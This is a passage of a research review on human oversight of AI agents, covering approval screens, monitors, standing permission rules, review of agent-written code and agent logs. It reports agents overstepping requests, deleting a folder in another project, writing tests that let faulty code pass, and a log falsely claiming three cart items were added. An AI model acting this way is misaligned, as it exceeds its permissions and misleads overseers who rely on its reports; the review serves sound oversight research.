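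| Consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Sensitivity (*d′*) rose with each screen, and people also became more willing to refuse. If people using the description screen had kept their *d′* of 1.26 but refused harmless requests as often as people using the consequence screen did, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests. Greater willingness to refuse would therefore account for about 12 percentage points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals, and better discrimination for the other 19.

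This split is a rough estimate. The rise of 0.52 in *d′* has a standard error of about 0.28, so its 95% interval just includes zero. The fall of 0.57 in *c* has a standard error of about 0.14. The evidence that people became more suspicious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became more discerning. Both standard errors are calculated as if all the decisions were independent, but each person made 12, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

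The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for harmless and unsafe requests. Yes-or-no answers can't test this, but Stanislaw and Todorov explain that researchers can check whether the spreads match by asking people to rate how sure they are.

They also warn against pooling people who differ in sensitivity or bias, as the calculation above does. For example, two operators might both have a *d′* of 2, but one refuses 98% of unsafe requests and 50% of harmless ones, while the other refuses 50% of unsafe requests and 2% of harmless ones. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a *d′* of only 1.28. A group can therefore appear less discerning than another just because its members differ more in how readily they refuse.

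Extra detail on a screen can lead an AI overseer to reject more correct recommendations without catching more errors, though people may respond differently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models accept or reject an assistant's recommendations. The models caught nearly every error whether or not they saw an account of the assistant's steps. But as the account became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the two strongest models barely changed. A designer who measured only how many errors the overseer caught would have missed this problem. Labeling each piece of evidence with the option it described greatly reduced the false alarms.

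### Twenty volunteers per screen

With so few people per screen, a couple of unusual participants could change the results. Each person judged about six unsafe requests. Replacing two people who approved all six with two who refused all six would have lowered a screen's unsafe approval rate by 10 points, more than the difference between the log and consequence screens. Hossain and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

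The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They had no work of their own to finish, so wrongly denying an action had no consequences for them. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that a person's criterion shifts with the consequences of each kind of answer, so someone with a deadline might approve more readily.

Half of the requests were malicious, far more than an operator would normally meet, and people miss more harmful requests when they are rare. If the rates stayed the same and only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, operators with the description screen would stop four or five harmful requests and refuse about 83 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, they would stop seven or eight harmful requests but refuse about 140 harmless ones. Stopping about three more harmful requests would be worth nearly 60 more wrongful denials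 if the harm were a leaked payroll file, but operators might look for a way to turn the prompts off.

### When the summary is wrong

Operators who use a consequence screen have to trust the monitor's account of what happened. The study did not test what people do when that account is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately false or incomplete summaries.

Research in medicine suggests that many people would follow a wrong summary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave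 the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, and a monitor that is usually right would give its users the same reason.

Links to the evidence help only if operators follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. The decisive evidence, such as the step that copied the bank details, should therefore appear on the screen rather than behind a link.

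The monitor made few errors in its own test, but it was weaker on violations spread over several steps. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of the 40 violations visible in a single step and 69 of the 80 spread over several. With only part of the record of the agent's actions, it caught 51 of those 80. A missed multi-step violation could produce a reassuring summary when the operator has little chance of noticing the problem unaided.

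A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. In another of Kurady and colleagues' insurance examples, an application starts with five facts that matter to the decision. Each stage condenses the file accurately for the next, but the underwriter sees only one of the five, and a loss "under investigation" becomes just a loss. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) found that in AI summaries of company filings, the share of facts that gave context fell from 25% to 9%. When a summary had changed an AI model's decision, restoring the missing context reversed the change in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when boilerplate or random facts were added instead. On an approval screen, the right response could be to reject "sends customer records" but approve "sends customer records with the names removed".

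The operator therefore needs to know what the summary leaves out. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, tries out a command before an AI model approves it. Its reports include the number of events omitted and what remains uncertain. The model also has instructions not to conclude that a command is safe just because no network connection or password use was observed, a reminder that could also help human operators.

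### Leaving the clear cases to the monitor

A monitor that can flag a rule-breaking action to an operator can also block it without asking. Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small AI models as the agents. Blocking reduced the number of malicious runs in which the agent carried out unauthorized actions from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

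These results look much better than those of people using any of the four screens, but the two tests used different cases. The test of the block repeatedly ran 24 attack templates, and the monitor had a complete and trustworthy record of the agents' actions. When the record was incomplete and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

The monitor also relied heavily on comparing the agent's actions with what the user had forbidden. Without that comparison, it caught 30 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69, and its false alerts on 120 harmless cases rose from five to 15. At least for this monitor, a general warning that an action involves sensitive data is a poor substitute for the user's own rule.

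Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. Operators would see fewer prompts, each with a better reason behind it. But they would face the cases with the least evidence, like the plant operators in Bainbridge's account, who were left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The study's participants were not in that position, so their 24.2% unsafe approval rate may not apply to operators who are.

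## Rules set in advance compared with approval of each action

Hossain and colleagues' monitor worked best when it had information about what the user had forbidden. A standing rule provides this information in advance by specifying whether the software should allow, ask about or block a whole class of actions. The bookkeeper in the invoice example could forbid sending payroll data to any outside address. The software would then block the email without showing a prompt that a tired person might approve.

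One rule can replace dozens of prompts, and people can decide on it before the work starts, without holding up a half-finished task. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users already have allow-rules, but these only remove prompts. People also have to forbid actions to be protected, and participants in an August 2026 experiment rarely did.

### One simulated day under three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. One of these was reading the person's bank transactions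 to help with the trip budget.

Thirty-four people used per-action approval and answered a prompt for every action. Another 44 used automated review, in which an AI model let eight required actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

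| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). About 1.4 more unrequested actions ran per person under standing rules than under per-action approval. Making several comparisons raises the chance that one looks significant by luck. When Yan corrected for this, the difference from per-action approval remained significant, but the difference from automated review narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). Most required actions went ahead under all three designs.

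Yan preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. Two of the predictions were that rules would take less time than approving each action, and that the results would match people's stated preferences better than those of automated review. The data supported neither. Rules saved an estimated 12.9 seconds, but the confidence interval ran from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. People with rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting the rules. They would not have to set them again the next day, so rules might save time over a longer period.

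### Most rules said "ask"

The 35 people set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". So they still chose to approve most of the risky actions one at a time.

Together they faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run automatically. The other 199 triggered approval prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved about 90% when prompted.

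The effect of "never" rules depended on the category. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so the ten people who chose "never" there blocked 20 overreach actions and no required ones. The other six "never" rules blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones. Someone who banned all spending, for instance, also blocked the airport ride they had asked for.

This gives people a good reason to avoid a flat ban on spending or sending. It is less clear why 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private information. They couldn't know that every such request would be overreach, and an assistant might sometimes need to read a message. But if those 23 people had chosen "never", the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 53%, about the same as with automated review.

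### Which requests people allowed

The table shows the share of prompts people approved for each overreach action. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven prompts. In the third group, people saw a prompt only if their rule for that category was "ask".

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
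| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People with rules approved each action more often than either of the other groups did. The airport call accounts for little of this difference. Without it, the overall approval rate is 61% for people with rules, compared with 32% and 40% for the other two groups.

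### Why people with rules approved more

Part of the gap could exist because the strictest people chose "never", which left a more permissive group than average to answer the prompts. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who chose "never" or "allow" would have refused every request in that category, the approval rate would still have been 54% (133 of 245).

Fatigue during the session is an unlikely cause, since the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach.

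People may instead have felt that their rule had already screened the requests. Someone who sets "ask" for spending and then sees a prompt about travel insurance may conclude that the system is working as arranged, and relax. But an "ask" rule forwards every request in its category, good or bad. The automated-review group provides indirect evidence against this explanation, because a model had screened their requests and they still approved only 46% of the overreaching ones. However, their instructions said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a prompt may have put them on guard.

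Response times give no clear sign that people with rules rushed, as they might have if they felt the work was already done. They took about 9.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.9 for per-action approval and 12.0 for automated review. These times rise with the share of prompts that involved overreach, which was 39% for per-action approval, 52% for rules and 70% for automated review.

Setting rules by category might also have changed what people considered when they judged an action. Someone who had just thought about whether an assistant may ever spend money could judge the lounge pass by its price and forget that they never asked for one.

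Yan's study can't show which explanation is right, because the three designs differed in several ways. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign some participants to write rules, show all participants the same seven prompts regardless of any rules they wrote, and ask for their reasons.

The recruitment adds some doubt because only 16 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group came from the first round, in which the software assigned designs at random. Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. The later recruits didn't create the result, since the gaps were larger in the first round alone, at 25.0 points between standing rules and per-action approval and 19.0 between standing rules and automated review.

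The first round left 34, 44 and 16 people in the three groups. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each design, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 600 times. More people may have abandoned the version with rules, or failed the checks that determined whose data counted. Those who remained in that group may have been more easygoing than the people in the others.

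### When an unrequested action is an error

The airport call shows why it is hard to treat all overreach as harm. Nobody had asked for the call, but at least 84% of each group approved it, presumably because it seemed helpful. A good human assistant sometimes does more than the job requires. Someone who reads the lounge-pass request, wants a pass and clicks "Allow" has made no use error by their own standards. The participants also had nothing at stake, since the money, messages and timesheet were imaginary.

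The rates in the table therefore show how often people accepted extras, some of which they may have wanted, rather than how often they gave unsafe approvals.

It is fairer to judge approvals against each person's own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, all participants said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. These included reading private messages that the user hadn't asked it to touch. Participants with rules saw 56 prompts for overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. These approvals are the most likely use errors in the study, though some people may have changed their minds when they saw a specific request.

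Rules also did not improve how often outcomes matched people's earlier preferences. Outcomes matched about 75% of the time with per-action approval and 74% with automated review. The estimated rate for standing rules was 3.3 points lower than for automated review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People felt about equally in control under all three designs, which fits Endsley's warning about relying on how aware people think they are.

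### Preferences and binding rules

A preference describes what someone would usually want, while a binding rule determines what the software does even if that person would later answer differently. In 22 cases, a participant gave the same firm answer ("automatically" or "never") to both examples in a category. The participant then chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases, and chose "ask" in ten. Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment, and recommends showing people, before they choose an "ask" rule, which actions it would send back to them.

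People may commit more readily when a rule is narrow. *Options, Not Clicks*, the earlier study of standing rules with 16 participants, tested a program called ConLeash that offers permissions of different widths. Someone who approves a file search can also allow later searches in the same folder, and the program asks again if the agent looks elsewhere. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with these narrow permissions, compared with 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. This supports the idea that Yan's categories were too broad, although participants were responding to a specific request and were granting permission rather than forbidding anything.

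Broad permissions can also surprise the people who grant them. The same participants considered four situations in which an earlier "Always Allow" let the agent do something riskier, and most said they had not expected it.

The researchers then replayed 50 real work sessions in which agents had gone outside a user's earlier permission 291 times. In one case, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. A whole-tool "Always Allow" caught none of these cases, while ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it checks whether an action looks dangerous, not whether it goes beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash usually responds by asking the user again, and the study doesn't report how often people then approve something harmful. In Yan's study, most of the overreach got through at that point.

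Even a "never" rule works only if the software can recognize the actions it covers. Yan sorted the 18 actions by hand, but also built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

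### Reusing and predicting earlier decisions

Software could also infer a person's rules from their past answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people whether an assistant could share particular data in imagined situations. People chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%. In the remaining 55% or so, they decided for that occasion only and asked the assistant to check again next time, much as Yan's participants preferred "ask".

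The researchers trained a program to predict these answers from each person's other decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it wrongly predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only about a quarter of the requests.

These figures cover the easier part of the problem, because the researchers trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. About 69% of those answers were "always", so approving everything would have scored about 69%. The predictor scored 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions.

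A program that predicts approvals accurately will also reproduce bad ones. People in the study shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. A predictor trained on the approvals in Yan's standing-rules group would learn that the assistant may read private messages. A record of clicks also doesn't distinguish preference from the fatigue that Salerno and colleagues warned about.

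Asking people about their general attitudes doesn't solve this. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine AI models predict the privacy choices of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu, Yang and colleagues. They gave the models information about people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes and sometimes their demographics, but not their past decisions. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of predicting "always" or "never", which is an easier task. Stated attitudes alone often predicted choices less well than experience with AI did, which also suggests that people's general views are a poor guide to what they will approve.

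A rule that software has inferred may also outlast the situation that produced it. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update their rules from a user's choices but give the user no way to prevent or undo the update. Both treat one decision as applying to all future circumstances.

One remedy is to keep binding rules separate from learned ones. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that asks less often about work similar to what the developer has approved, and more often after refusals. The program itself enforces the agent's firm prohibitions, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", so a run of approvals can't weaken them and the AI model can't overlook them.

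The evidence for the learned part is limited. The researchers gave Hedwig the decision history of an imaginary cautious developer and had it make 11 changes to files. An AI judge rated four of the changes as needing a check. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, which had the same preferences only as written instructions, stopped for two of the four. With the history of a more permissive developer, Hedwig stopped four times when the judge rated a check as unnecessary.

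## Code changes that look right: diff views and passing tests

A prohibition like Hedwig's can keep an agent out of certain files, but somebody still has to check that the changes it is allowed to make are correct, usually with a diff view and automated test results. In an October 2026 experiment, people who could see the full code and a passing test result failed to fix 43 of 71 planted defects, and in most of those cases they were confident that the code was right.

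### What a reviewer has to do with a diff

Suppose a gym needs software to total each member's charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges make no difference. An agent proposes the following change, in which a plus sign marks each added line:

```
  for charge in charges:
      if charge.status == "approved":
          total += charge.amount
+     elif charge.status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
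+         continue
```

The new lines make the program skip refunds and cancellations. They look tidy and run without an error, but the program should subtract refunds. A member who paid $40 and got it back would still have a total of $40.

A reviewer has to find these two lines, perhaps among hundreds of others, and work out what they do when the program runs. The reviewer must also notice that no line subtracts the refund. This is the hardest part, because a diff can't mark a line that the agent left out. The reviewer must already know the refund rule or look it up in the original request.

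A diff also omits other information that reviewers need. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) lists questions that reviewers ask, drawn from earlier research: why the author made the change, whether it works, what other code uses the changed parts, how that code handles the change, and whether the project already contains something similar. A diff helps with the first two questions, but answering the others usually requires opening other files.

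### What a passing test shows

An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass doesn't show whether the code works on other inputs. The table shows three possible tests of the gym's software.

| Charges in the test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Does the test reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 | No |
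| $40 approved, $15 cancelled | $40 | $40 | No |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 | Yes |

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that such tests are no longer independent evidence that the code is correct. If an agent confused refunds with cancellations, it could write the third test to expect a total of $40, and the faulty code would pass.

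### Thirty-six people and 71 silent defects

The gym example is adapted from an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent produced correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing over their work. Code that visibly failed did not pass the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

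Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The agent's edits went straight into a code editor, and the researchers did not compare diff views. The experiment therefore shows how people check plausible code, but not whether a diff view would have helped them.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people resolved the billing defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a class timetable, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A different set of defects could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

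Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had performed. One person said that the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants checked about as often in both rounds, but were better at recognizing defects in the second. Operators at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so their rate may be closer to that of the first round.

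Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### How people missed the defects

Participants did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40, they examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more cases without going through all these stages, at least once by reading and editing the code directly.

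The table divides the 43 unresolved cases by the point at which the review failed. The cases come from all six tasks, but all the examples use billing. The last column applies the device makers' three categories, which the researchers did not use.

| What happened | Cases | What it would look like in the billing task | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 | Sees the check pass and hands over the code | Perception or cognition |
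| Made only a general check | 23 | Reruns the supplied example, or asks the agent to "check" the code | Perception or cognition |
| Tested a relevant but different risk | 5 | Tests a cancelled charge, which the code handles correctly | Cognition |
| Misread revealing evidence | 5 | Tests a charge and an equal refund, gets $40, and doesn't realize that the total should be zero | Cognition |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Sees that the code ignores refunds, but the final version still does | Action |

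In all but nine of these cases, the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. Most participants were checking something, so a reminder to check the code probably wouldn't have helped much.

The first two rows are hard to classify. Some people may have overlooked the rule about refunds, which is a failure of perception. Others may have known the rule but believed that a passing check covered it, which is a failure of cognition. One participant described the second, saying that when the test cases and the required check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A device maker would use interviews to tell the two apart. Displaying the refund rule beside the code would help someone who had overlooked it, but someone who trusted the check would need to know what it left out.

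Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools show what a passing check establishes and point out requirements that no test covers. In the billing task, the screen could display "All checks passed. No check includes a refund." They haven't tested this idea. It would require software that can match tests to requirements, and an agent that misunderstood a requirement might match them wrongly.

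### Confidence, time and earlier failures

In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Average confidence was 4.08 on the timetable task, which nearly everyone got wrong, and 4.50 on billing, which most people got right, so a company couldn't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which changes need a second look. Displays of agent logs can also raise confidence without making people more accurate.

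People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points higher out of 5 on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap doesn't show that slower reading would have caught more defects. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they didn't. A product that measured supervision by counting clicks and keystrokes could misclassify careful reading as inattention.

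A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Perhaps one success was enough to restore their trust in the agent.

However, the second group contained only six people, and one more success among its 11 cases would have made the difference statistically insignificant (Fisher's exact test). The published figures are also inconsistent by one case. The two groups add up to 13 successes out of 35, but the reported overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is too weak a basis for designing a product that plants occasional failures to keep reviewers alert.

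Operators at work could do better or worse than these participants. Two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than a usually reliable agent would. But the tasks had no real consequences, and one participant reported putting in less effort for that reason. The programs were also short, and a reviewer on a large project would have much more code to search.

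### The order of the files

Many review tools list changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. The researchers asked 106 developers to review a change to five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They randomly assigned each developer to one of two versions, which differed only in that those two files were swapped.

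One defect was much like the timetable error. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The defect was found by 34 of 56 people (61%) when this file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last.

The other defect was a missing `break`, an instruction that stops the program from continuing into the next case. Without it, the program overcharged for shipping to the UK. 26 of 50 people found this defect when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Position may have mattered less because the neighboring cases each had a `break`, which made the omission easier to see, whereas to find the discount error a reviewer had to compare the code with the comment above it.

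On average, participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about 73% of them said the position of the discount error had not affected whether they found it. Interviews may therefore not reveal an influence that people don't notice.

A file's position in the list is much more weakly associated with later bug fixes. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were involved in a bug fix the next time someone changed them, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. The study identified bug fixes by searching developers' descriptions for words such as "fix" and "error", a crude method that counted more than half of all the files as defective. Files near the end of an alphabetical list may also differ from those near the start in ways unrelated to review. The experiment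 is better evidence that position can make reviewers miss a defect, while the project data suggest that its effect on overall quality is small.

Showing the files in a different order may help reviewers. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments when a tool reordered the files, and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer defects, though. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later.

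Coding agents often choose the names of new files, and in an alphabetical list those names help determine what the operator reads first.

### Large changes and unrelated edits

Reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small changes than in large ones. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two large ones with planted defects. The small change also had different content and defects, so size may not fully explain the gap.

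In the same study, people with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, were better at finding defects that require combining information from several parts of the code. It made almost no difference for other defects. For example, an agent might change one file to record refunds as negative numbers while another file still subtracts refunds from the total, so each refund increases the total. Each file looks reasonable alone, so to find the defect the reviewer has to remember the first while reading the second.

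Baum and colleagues tested whether placing related parts of a change together made reviews more efficient. The results suggested that it did but were inconclusive, partly because the experiment had fewer participants than planned.

As a change grows, each file also gets less attention. Rahman and colleagues estimate that every additional file reduces the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60%. But in their data, changes to about ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while changes to two or three files had a rate above 60%. Developers choose the size of a change to suit the work, so we can't tell from these figures what effect splitting a particular change would have.

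An agent may also mix the requested change with unrelated edits. Di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers to review a new feature and a reorganization of existing code in a simple computer game. Half received both in one change, and the others received them as two separate changes. The code contained three defects to find.

| | Edits mixed together | Edits separated |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 14 | 14 |
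| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Separating the edits did not help reviewers find more defects, though a study this small could have missed a modest benefit. Separating them did reduce false alarms, in which a reviewer reported a problem with correct code. For example, one reviewer of the mixed change wrongly objected that only one class in the code used a certain method, when related classes used it too.

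A false alarm in a code review resembles a wrongful denial at an approval prompt. The operator may send the agent to repair code that works, and the repair may introduce a real defect. The only clear benefit of separating the edits was fewer false alarms, which a test that counted only the defects people found would have missed.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey on reviewing AI-written code, some respondents described having the code split into smaller pieces, or rejecting it until a person could explain it. They relied less on trust in the author and on the author's explanations than they did when reviewing code written by people, but they did not use more kinds of checks.

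### Lines the diff view hides

Diff views usually hide most of the unchanged code until the reviewer clicks to expand it. None of these experiments tested whether the number of hidden lines affects what reviewers find. Showing more lines would plausibly help, since a defect may depend on a hidden line, and a reviewer who can't see how the program uses a method may raise a false alarm. But expanding everything would make the change longer to read, which could cancel the benefit.

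Researchers could test whether seeing the surrounding code helps reviewers judge a change by giving them all the same change, randomly choosing who sees the code around it, and counting missed defects and false alarms. Until someone does this, designers are relying on convention and judgment to decide how many lines a diff view shows.

### Labeling code as machine-written

A diff view could also mark which lines came from an AI system. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some passages carried a label saying an AI tool had generated them, although people had written all of the original code. The same passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference in how people read them came from the label and not from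 the quality of the code.

People spent longer looking at labeled passages. The increase was about 5 seconds for a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. The difference was small for very short passages.

The distance participants' eyes moved between stopping points did not change. Shorter movements usually indicate closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labeled code without reading it more thoroughly. Several participants had said they reviewed it more thoroughly.

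The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether people found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time was useful. Besides giving a warning, the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and either could have attracted attention.

The prompt may be more promising than the label. Fourteen of the 32 participants used it when reviewing the code. Some read it as a description of what the code was for, and others treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth to check the code against it. A reviewer of the gym's software would need to make that comparison, provided the prompt mentioned refunds. If an agent writes nearly all the code in a project, a label on every passage would soon give reviewers no information, and they would probably respond to it less as they got used to it, but each passage would still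 have its own prompt.

### The effort of checking AI-written code

Checking takes effort even when AI makes the overall work easier. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants complete three Python tasks. Some conditions offered the same AI model through different interfaces, and one offered no AI. With AI, people reported a lower workload, finished sooner and wrote more accurate code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the effort of checking statistically accounted for part of the increase.

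To estimate that effort, they combined signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, and switches between activities. Some of these signs are ambiguous. A person may pause because checking is hard, because they are already tired, or because they are reading carefully. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who resolved a silent defect spent more of their time not typing. A designer who tried to reduce every sign of effort could discourage the checking that finds defects.

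*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), by contrast, found that AI help increased workload when the task was to understand existing code. This held for short and long programs and at every level of experience. The paper's explanation is that people still had to understand the code, and also had to manage the AI's answers and check them against their own understanding. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. An AI that writes code removes some of the work, but someone trying to understand code still has to read it.

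Reviewing an agent's changes is closer to the second task. An AI-written explanation beside a diff might therefore add work, because a careful reviewer has to check both the explanation and the code. A less careful reviewer could save effort by reading only the explanation. But the explanation might repeat a mistake in the code, for example with a statement that the change to the gym's software "correctly handles refunds and cancellations".

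## Agent logs and the search for errors in them

In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, a chronological log helped people judge individual requests. An operator who returns to a finished run has a harder job, because the log is longer, an error could be anywhere in it, and part of it is the agent's own account of its work.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They watched people use the existing log, tried out three ways of summarizing it, and then compared a new interface with the original. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The first two studies are what device makers would call formative evaluations.

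### What people missed in the original log

Magentic-UI displays the task, the agent's plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and a final answer. A second panel shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots, each of which operators can open from the matching action. Participants in the first study found the text long, repetitive, and hard to resume reading after looking away.

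Participants ran three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

One of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts ended with the wrong result. The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

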